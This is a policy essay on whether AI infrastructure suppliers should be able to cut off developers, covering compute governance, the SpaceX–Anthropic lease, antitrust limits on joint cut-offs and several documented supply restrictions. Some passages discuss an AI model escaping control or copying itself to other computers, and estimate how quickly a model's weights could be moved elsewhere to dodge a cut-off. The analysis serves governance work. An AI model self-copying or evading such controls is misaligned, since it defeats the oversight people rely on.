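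Developers can also protect themselves by contract before they come to depend on a supplier. They can insist on a longer notice period or pay another company to keep some capacity in reserve. Anthropic is large enough to bargain for such terms, but a start-up that needs scarce chips immediately may have to accept whatever notice period the supplier offers.

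## The case for cutting off AI judged dangerous

A supplier might stop serving a developer because it thinks the developer's AI is dangerous, whether or not the two compete. Some AI researchers want infrastructure owners to have this power, since it may be one of the few ways to stop a dangerous system quickly. A strict neutrality duty could remove this power, and Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill would largely do so for model providers.

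### Compute providers as enforcers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. A supplier can also withhold chips from a particular customer, whereas anyone can copy a leaked algorithm.

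Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what this would mean for companies that rent out compute. They gave these companies four roles:

- as securers, they protect AI models and data centres from theft and sabotage;
- as record keepers, they note who their large customers are and how much compute each one uses;
- as verifiers, they check what customers are doing with the compute;
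- as enforcers, they restrict or stop service to customers that break the rules.

Providers can do some of this without reading a customer's data, because information they mostly have already is enough to distinguish training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job has used. They can make the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the time they run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. President Trump revoked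 the order in January 2025.

Such an estimate shows how big a training run is but is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. Finding that out requires testing the model, which an infrastructure provider usually can't do. Heim and colleagues saw providers as intermediaries that would help apply government rules. Their argument gives much less support to a provider that decides for itself whether a customer's AI is dangerous.

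Stopping supply also works better against some dangers than others. If a model is out of control in one data centre, or criminals are using rented chips to attack other computers, the owner can switch the machines off. If a developer is training a model it shouldn't, losing the cluster delays the training until the developer finds another. But a cut-off doesn't affect copies of a model already running elsewhere. Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers, so any one of them could slow it down but probably not stop it.

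A cut-off can increase the danger. If a careful developer loses its compute, a more reckless one may take the lead. A developer that expects to lose its compute after a bad safety test also has a reason not to disclose the result.

### Musk's "harm humanity" reservation

In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which contains roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", but would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

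Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. A social media post doesn't normally change a signed contract. If the contract contains no such right, SpaceX might have to pay damages for taking the chips back early, unless the ordinary notice terms let it end the contract.

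Musk's wording is also vague. Taken literally, it allows SpaceX to act only after an AI has done harm, which would be too late to prevent the disasters that safety researchers fear most. "Harm humanity" could also cover anything from helping to make a biological weapon to putting people out of work. The posts include no test for harm and no way to dispute a decision. Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. The risk had grown by June, because Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data centre.

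### A competitor as the judge of harm

SpaceX's AI model, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude. A neutral judge would weigh the danger from Claude against the harm a cut-off would do to Anthropic and its users. SpaceX would also have to consider its rental income and how much Grok would gain from a weaker Anthropic.

These two interests conflict. An analyst quoted by Roytburg expected the Colossus 1 lease to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit, and estimated Grok's annual revenue at less than $1 billion. On those figures, SpaceX had more reason to overlook a danger than to invent one. If Grok became popular enough to need the chips, the bias would probably reverse. SpaceX could then judge the same evidence differently from one year to the next.

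Musk's opinion of Anthropic has already changed once. About three months before the deal, he called the company "evil" and "misanthropic". In May he wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and come away impressed. He may have learned more about Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether that or a change in his commercial interests was the reason. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years and that the provision mattered less than who was in charge of it.

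The reservation could influence Anthropic even if SpaceX never used it. Anthropic might accept a higher rent or avoid criticising SpaceX, because it can't predict how Musk would judge the next incident. The conflict of interest would also be a problem if SpaceX had real evidence that a model was escaping control, because Anthropic would have good reason to suspect a pretext and the two companies might lose time arguing about motives.

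### Private discretion and public orders

Governments can also restrict AI models they consider dangerous. In June 2026 the United States placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the controls. Export controls limit who may receive a product, while a compute cut-off removes the means of making or running it. In both cases, someone outside the company decides that its AI is too risky to leave unrestricted.

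A government order to cut off a developer has some clear advantages. The government doesn't sell a competing model, and it can bind every supplier at once, so the developer can't avoid the order by switching suppliers. Congress and voters can also hold officials accountable for an order in a way they can't with Musk.

But officials may have motives other than safety, such as trade policy or a dispute with the company. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. Public decisions can be as unpredictable as private ones. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his "ad hoc crackdown" worse than anything Biden had proposed. The government may have lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to correct a mistake, because the danger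 had passed, or because officials had prepared the first decision badly.

### Joint cut-offs

One supplier can rarely stop a developer that has several, so an effective cut-off might need all of them to act together. American law is much stricter about joint action than about a supplier acting alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't cover a supplier that acts alone, although the separate rules on monopolies may still apply. When several companies agree not to deal with another, lawyers call it a group boycott.

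Felstead explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They condemn some kinds "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. These usually include agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that a boycott is most likely to be illegal per se when the participants are dominant or control something the target needs to compete. A group of the largest cloud companies might well fit that description.

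*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) involved something close to a joint safety cut-off. A trade association refused to give a manufacturer's gas burner its seal of approval, and gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The manufacturer alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because a boycott of that kind would be illegal per se. Cloud companies would run a similar risk if they agreed to turn away any developer whose model failed a test that they, as rival model makers, had helped to design.

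Good intentions may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

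The legal risk depends on how companies organise a joint response. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also pause work on similar models. Felstead assessed four ways of arranging such a pause, and his reasoning applies fairly easily to suppliers.

| Arrangement | Pause by developers | Equivalent cut-off by suppliers | Risk under section 1 |
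|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each developer makes its own choice, perhaps under public pressure | Each supplier decides alone | Low |
| Agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause after a failed test | Suppliers promise each other to cut off a developer that fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same outside auditor that it will pause when the auditor reports a failure | Each supplier promises the auditor that it will cut off any developer that fails | Still significant, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
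| Legal requirement | The law orders the pause | The law orders the cut-off | None |

### The "pace the frontier" lawsuit

A current lawsuit may show how far companies can legally cooperate on safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California.

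The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times their loss). Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely on what executives wrote and told the press, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman then announced that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this proves that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

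The case is about companies slowing their own work, so it won't directly settle whether they can boycott someone else. But suppliers should be careful about what they announce. If SpaceX cut off a developer and publicly urged Google to do the same, and Google replied that it agreed, a plaintiff could call the exchange an agreement. Felstead points out that courts don't find a conspiracy just because competitors watch and follow each other. Much therefore depends on whether judges see the executives' statements as commitments or only as similar opinions. Antitrust class actions usually take years, so a ruling is unlikely to come in time for a safety emergency.

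An antitrust exemption from Congress would give companies more certainty. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also called the request a ruse and proposed a structure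 for safety talks instead.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department can, for instance, write a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned agreement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

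Guidance may be enough for companies that want to share test results, but it offers less protection for a joint cut-off, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. A developer that lost its compute could claim billions of dollars, and a court would triple any damages it awarded. Suppliers that wanted to act together would be safer asking the government to order the cut-off.

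### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Several safeguards, some drawn from studies of other shared resources, could make it harder for a supplier to disguise an attack on a rival as a safety measure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties in proportion to the offence, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Musk promises none of these in his posts. However, the owner of a data centre may have only minutes to act, whereas a fishing village can usually take a few days to deal with a rule-breaker.

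Published criteria allow the fastest response in an emergency, because the supplier and the developer agree on them beforehand. A contract could allow a cut-off if, for example, someone steals the model or it copies itself to other computers without permission. But a new kind of danger may not be on the list, and changing the list takes time. Someone must also judge whether a listed event has happened, and the two companies may disagree.

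An outside decision-maker, such as a government office or an independent auditor, would make that judgement instead of the competitor. It might decide within hours if it had staff on call who already knew the developer's systems, but would probably need weeks if it started from nothing. It could also decide before a large training run begins, when a delay costs money but there is no new model to contain. Sastry and colleagues discussed an arrangement of this kind, in which several parties would have to consent before a risky run could start, much as releasing some nuclear weapons requires more than one person.

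Advance notice lets an honest developer save its half-trained models and move its users elsewhere. Even two weeks can be too short. When xAI gave customers about that long before retiring several of its own models in May 2026, one customer complained of having just spent time and money switching to one of them. But a developer that wants to evade the cut-off could use the notice period to copy its model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, and copying it over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes. A supplier could therefore stop a dangerous training run immediately but keep serving the developer's existing users during the notice period, unless the model they were using was itself dangerous.

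If the developer can appeal before the cut-off, the supplier has to wait until the appeal is over. An appeal afterwards causes no delay, but may come too late for a developer that has already lost its customers. One compromise would let the supplier suspend service immediately for a short time, perhaps 72 hours, after which service would resume unless an outside body extended the suspension. The rules could also require the supplier to compensate the developer for a false alarm, and to leave the reclaimed chips idle instead of using them for its own models. These requirements would remove much of the profit from inventing a danger. They would also make suppliers more reluctant to act on a real danger they weren't sure about, so it might be better to set the compensation below the developer's full loss.

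## What the known restrictions on rivals show

AI companies have restricted supply to competitors several times, and so far they have mostly given commercial or contractual reasons rather than fears about the customer's AI. The best-documented cases concern model access. In some, the supplier openly cited the customer's ownership or conduct, while in others it blamed a shortage.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

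In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's coding assistant let users choose between models from several developers and was earning about $100 million a year. Ramzanali and Rajan report that less than a month later, before anyone had officially announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose access to Claude 3 models within five days.

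Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf published before the start-up Cognition bought the company, describes the loss of nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought directly from Anthropic for three Claude models. Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It stopped offering the three models to free users unless they entered an access key from their own Anthropic account. As a stopgap, it also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

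Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic cofounder who thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, also mentioned limited compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the cut. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had been willing to pay for the full capacity (Techzine, 2025). A shortage could explain why Anthropic had to limit supply to some customers, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf was one of them.

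Later events support Kaplan's main explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Within days, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that had previously required their own keys. Windsurf competed with Anthropic's Claude Code throughout, so Anthropic was apparently willing to supply a competing coding assistant as long as OpenAI didn't own it. New capacity may also have helped, since Kaplan had said Anthropic was adding capacity from Amazon.

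Press reports described frustrated users, some of whom left for competing assistants, but there are no public figures for how many left or how much revenue Windsurf lost. Ramzanali and Wheeler call Anthropic's decision a "kill switch". The term describes the speed of the decision better than its effect, because Windsurf stayed in business and still had Gemini and some Claude capacity. A company that depended on Claude alone might not have survived.

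### OpenAI's own access to Claude

Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had also withdrawn OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to their internal tools and compared it with their own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service" or, without approval, to train competing models (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

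OpenAI replied that AI companies normally test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, a spokesperson called the decision disappointing and noted that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. Neither The Decoder nor Crouse mentions any advance notice.

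The two accounts differ on how much access OpenAI lost. Crouse reports that Anthropic would still let OpenAI use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would allow such uses in general but did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI lost little more than a coding tool if it did qualify, but otherwise its researchers also lost a convenient way to compare their models' safety with a competitor's.

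The commercial harm was probably small in either case, because OpenAI trains its own models and GPT-5 was nearly ready for release. Anthropic also had a more specific complaint than it had against Windsurf. But when a contract forbids customers from building competing products, almost any customer that becomes a serious rival will breach it. The supplier can then cite the contract whether it wants to protect its technology or weaken a competitor. Evidence of whether Anthropic enforces the term equally strictly against customers too small to threaten it would help distinguish these motives.

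In January 2026 Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude, which xAI had been accessing through the coding assistant Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic was blocking its customer's customer. A developer that buys model access through an intermediary may therefore be no safer from a cut-off than one that buys directly.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI had provided models to Cursor for nearly four years, and its start-up fund had led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker in 2023.

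OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November 2026 as the shut-off date, giving Cursor about two and a half months. OpenAI described this as the longest notice its contract allowed. It would not supply Cursor with any future models, including Astra, which was due next. Cursor's users could keep using the OpenAI models they had until the shut-off, but customers of competing coding assistants might soon have better ones.

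OpenAI cited its "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts" as its reason. It wrote that Twitter had broken an agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. It also mentioned safety, arguing that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them. None of these complaints was about Cursor's own conduct.

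The timing is easier to explain, because OpenAI could cancel the agreement only within a limited period after Cursor changed hands and had to decide quickly whether to trust the new owner. A company without any AI business might also hesitate to supply a buyer that had broken earlier contracts. But OpenAI sells its own coding assistant, Codex, and had just fought a lawsuit brought by Musk. Its stated reason may be sincere, but the decision also served its commercial interests.

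Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", but Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. The announcement therefore shows that OpenAI planned a cut-off, but not that service ended on the proposed date. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that within hours an Anthropic cofounder promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Since July, Cursor had also offered Grok 4.5, a model it developed with the AI unit of SpaceX, its new owner (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

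Cursor was thus much better prepared than Windsurf had been, although developers who preferred OpenAI's models would still have to change models or tools. Anthropic made its offer only seven months after restricting xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. By August it was renting compute from SpaceX, which may have made it more willing to serve a SpaceX subsidiary.

### Microsoft and the Bing index

An older dispute involved an input that was harder to replace, the index of the web behind Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft also licensed this index to smaller search engines. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to Bing. DuckDuckGo, You.com and Neeva, which all used Bing's data, introduced their own AI search tools.

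Bloomberg's *Microsoft Threatens to Restrict Data From Rival AI Search Tools* (2023) reported in March that Microsoft had told at least two customers that using its search index for AI chat tools broke their contracts, and that it might end their licences. Microsoft confirmed that it had contacted partners who were "out of compliance" and said that it enforced its terms "across the board". The more detailed allegations came from unnamed people.

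Only Microsoft and Google indexed the entire web, and Google's restrictions had led nearly all other search engines to use Bing. Losing the licence would therefore have endangered a customer's ordinary search engine as well as its chatbot. Microsoft's threat is documented, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft carried it out. It might not have needed to, because a customer with so few alternatives could drop its chatbot to keep the licence.

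Two years later, on 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs. It encouraged customers to move to an Azure service that feeds search results to AI agents. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that customers had about 90 days to move and that the replacement cost significantly more. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

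Nothing in these reports shows that Microsoft retired the product to harm rival chatbots. But a small company that wanted Bing's results for its own chatbot then had to get them through Microsoft's AI platform. A rule that only required Microsoft to treat similar customers alike might not have prevented this, because Microsoft withdrew the product from all its smaller customers.

### Google's cap on Meta

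Google's restriction of Meta is harder to interpret because it happened during a severe shortage and Google gave no competitive reason. Around March 2026, Google told Meta it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to a Financial Times account relayed in Aaj News' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). Meta told staff to use tokens, the units of text that models process, more efficiently. Nusca (2026) reported in *Google*, a Fortune article, that the limits were still in place in late June.

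Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and detect scams because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models. The Star's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports* (2026) reports that Meta has increasingly used its newer model, Muse Spark, to depend less on outside suppliers. That shift began before the restrictions became public, and the restrictions probably accelerated it. If Google was trying to weaken Meta, the main effect may have been to reduce Google's own future sales.

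A good deal of evidence suggests that Google really was short of compute. It also limited several other customers. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that in June Google arranged to rent 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX as "bridge capacity" for $920 million a month. That is roughly $8,400 per chip per month, and a company with plenty of idle chips would be unlikely to pay a competitor that much. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. The cloud division's order backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter.

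The shortage also affected Google's own staff and subscribers. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that Google researchers had to queue for computing resources. Quartz (2026) described complaints from Gemini subscribers who reached their usage limits after a few prompts. Google responded by changing how it counted usage, so that complex requests and long conversations used more of a subscriber's quota.

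Google had also just agreed to rent its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to Meta for training new models. *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google TPUs for AI training* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Meta signed the deal in February 2026. If Google had wanted to hold back Meta's AI, it would have had more reason to refuse these chips than to limit a model that Meta used for content moderation.

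However, the TPU deal also shows that Google could choose how to divide its capacity. Chips that it rents to Meta or Anthropic can't run Gemini for other customers at the same time. Even while researchers queued, Google may have given priority to products that compete with Meta's. The report of the cap came from three unnamed people, and neither company would comment on it to the Financial Times. Shortage is the more likely explanation, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Google divided the available capacity fairly.

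### Telling a shortage from exclusion

A supplier can exclude a rival even during a real shortage, because it still has to decide whose orders to cut. Suppose a company has 2,400 units of computing capacity and its customers order 3,000, of which one rival orders 1,000 and the others order 2,000 in total. Even if the supplier fills 80% of every order, the rival loses 200 units, probably more than any other customer, simply because of the size of its order. The Financial Times' sources explained Meta's position in much the same way, saying that its demand was exceptionally high.

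The supplier could also split the same 2,400 units by giving the rival 600 and the others 1,800, which would fill only 60% of the rival's order but 90% of everyone else's. An investigator would need to compare these percentages, because the number of units each customer lost is not very informative.

Even unequal percentages might have an innocent cause. Suppose the rival used 500 units in the previous quarter and the other customers used 1,500. A rule that lets every customer buy 20% more than in the previous quarter would give the rival 600 units and the others 1,800, as in the unequal case. The supplier could have adopted this rule to stop customers from hoarding capacity, or because it knew the rival was growing fastest. The investigator would have to find out when and why the supplier wrote the rule.

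| Evidence about Google and Meta | More consistent with shortage | More consistent with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rules | Google set them before Meta placed its order and applied them to everyone | Google changed the rules after Meta ordered, or made exceptions for other customers |
| Similar customers that don't compete with Google | Customers of similar size and growth received about the same share of their orders | Those customers received nearly everything they ordered |
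| Google's own products | Products that compete with Meta's also had to accept limits | Those products grew without limits while Meta waited |
| Price | Meta could have had more capacity by paying what others paid | Google refused Meta at a price that it accepted from others |
| Internal messages | Staff discussed delivery dates and revenue | Staff discussed slowing down Meta's AI work |
| Later supply | Meta's limits eased when new chips arrived | Meta's limits stayed after other customers' limits ended |

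The comparison with non-rivals would probably be the most useful, because it doesn't require anyone to guess what Google's managers were thinking. But there may be few suitable companies to compare. Meta buys so much that there may be no similar customer outside the technology industry, and its work may be easier to postpone than a hospital's or a bank's. If Google gave urgent work priority, Meta could get less than a bank for reasons unrelated to competition.

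Internal messages could reveal motives more directly, but a regulator or court would normally have to force the company to hand them over. Messages can also mislead, because an engineer with no say in the decision might joke about starving Meta of chips, while the managers who decide may know better than to put a bad motive in writing. Messages are most convincing when they match an unexplained difference in how the supplier filled its orders.

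Favouritism towards a company's own products is harder to judge. A company that built its chips for its own use has an obvious reason to serve itself first, and doing so can weaken a rival even if the company doesn't intend to harm it. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill, such favouritism could be illegal even during a shortage.

### Model access and raw compute

Developers restricted model access selectively in the Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor cases. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly linked these decisions to who owned the customer or what the customer or its owner had done, so we don't need to infer the selectivity from delivery records. The cases don't prove that the restrictions did lasting damage to competition, since Windsurf and Cursor could turn to other models and OpenAI had its own.

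There is no similarly documented case of an owner of chips or data centres taking raw compute away from a competing frontier developer. The closest known case is the FTC's finding that a cloud company put a start-up's access to chips behind that of an AI partner. Ramzanali and Rajan, who describe the finding, don't name either company or say whether the two competed. The cloud company may only have wanted to keep a larger customer happy. Meta also excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp, but that kept competitors from users, not from compute.

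Evidence about model access is a poor substitute for evidence about compute. Anthropic sells Claude to thousands of businesses, so dropping one of them costs it relatively little, and it can move the freed capacity to other customers almost immediately. The owner of a data centre may receive billions of dollars a year from a single developer and would have to find a replacement large enough to rent the whole site. Showing that suppliers use compute to harm rival developers would require evidence from compute contracts, such as a supplier's refusal to provide chips it had available.

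The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Windsurf's users noticed when models disappeared, so the company had to explain why. Meta learned about its limits around March, but the public heard about them only in late June. A developer that receives its chips two months late may never complain, because it still needs the supplier and doesn't want to worry its investors. It may not even know that another customer received the chips first.

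News coverage also overrepresents restrictions, because a dispute between Musk and Sam Altman attracts more attention than a cloud company that delivers a competitor's chips on time. These cases therefore can't show how often suppliers restrict rivals, or whether they treat rivals worse than other customers on average. A regulator could find out by requiring the largest suppliers to hand over several years of records on orders, delivery dates and refused requests.

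## Whether an AI developer could survive losing a supplier

No frontier developer is known to have lost a large data centre to a competitor, so any estimate of the harm has to start from contracts and company accounts. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is the best one to examine, because both companies have described it in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic also buys from an unusually large number of suppliers, so if losing one would hurt it badly, a smaller developer would probably suffer more.

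### The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic

Public accounts of the contract disagree about its length and price, mostly because the two companies kept changing it.

SpaceX first published the terms on 20 May 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for compute in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX was adding capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison (2026) reproduced.

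Musk then described what sounded like a much smaller commitment. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him calling the deal a "180-day lease" and writing that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He added that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

An amended prospectus of 1 June largely reconciles the two accounts by adding that neither side could end the agreements during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk had given the deal's minimum length and the prospectus its maximum. SpaceX could earn at most $45 billion, if neither side ended the agreements early, and Anthropic had committed to only a small part of that.

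The figures rose in the autumn. On 30 September, Reuters reported from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the maximum was $84.5 billion (relayed in IT之家, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). The public version of 26 October replaced that figure with $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared both companies' filings and found that the two had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should be in December.

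The agreements still let either side cancel on 90 days' notice, but not yet. Neither side can give notice under one agreement until some time in January 2027, or under another until some time in March. If SpaceX gave notice on 1 January and 1 March, supply would end on 1 April and 30 May. If the protected periods run to the end of those months, the dates move to 1 May and 29 June.

Anthropic's firm commitment is therefore still only about 10% to 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum. At $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would owe SpaceX between $12 billion and $19 billion before the earliest possible exit, depending on how the two agreements divide the payments.

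The prospectus doesn't give the month in 2029 when the contract ends. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that payments at the full rate would reach $120.5 billion sometime between late July and early December 2029, so either the companies extended the original May end date or Anthropic doesn't expect to spend the maximum. The filings don't show how many chips each agreement covers. SpaceX argued that it didn't have to file the agreements with the SEC because a business can't depend substantially on a contract that either side can leave so easily. Outsiders therefore can't use SpaceX's filings to check for other grounds for termination, such as a version of Musk's "harm humanity" reservation.

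### SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute

Neither company publishes this share, but one can estimate it from spending or from electricity.

SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that this customer is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter at $9.86 billion. If the identification is correct and both companies count the payments in the same way, SpaceX received about 51% of that spending.

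SpaceX's share of the actual computing is probably lower. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter, almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX, although Anthropic doesn't name the seller. Suppose SpaceX charges *p* times as much as the other suppliers for the same amount of computing. Its share is then

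(5.03 / *p*) / (5.03 / *p* + 4.83)

which gives 51% if the prices are equal, 41% if SpaceX charges half as much again, and 34% if it charges double.

The estimate based on electricity is lower still. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 gigawatts in 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Colossus 1 would provide more than 300 megawatts, and the site has about 220,000 GPUs. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, which would need about 440 megawatts at the same power per GPU. If capacity has since grown in proportion to the monthly payment, SpaceX will supply about 1.1 gigawatts when delivery is complete, or 22% of Anthropic's 2026 total.

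This calculation assumes that a dollar buys as much capacity as it did in June and that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts working by the end of the year. Newer chips also do more calculations with the same electricity. A third is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true figure could be between a fifth and a half.

### Anthropic's other suppliers and its own data centres

Anthropic has promised to spend much more with other suppliers than it has spent with them so far. In the table, Google's figure comes from the amended prospectus that Rijo describes, and SpaceX's comes from the October version. Parekh took the other figures from a draft.

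| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | What it covers, or what could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | More than $160 billion | Google-designed TPUs |
| Google | About $121 billion | Cloud computing |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs; either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
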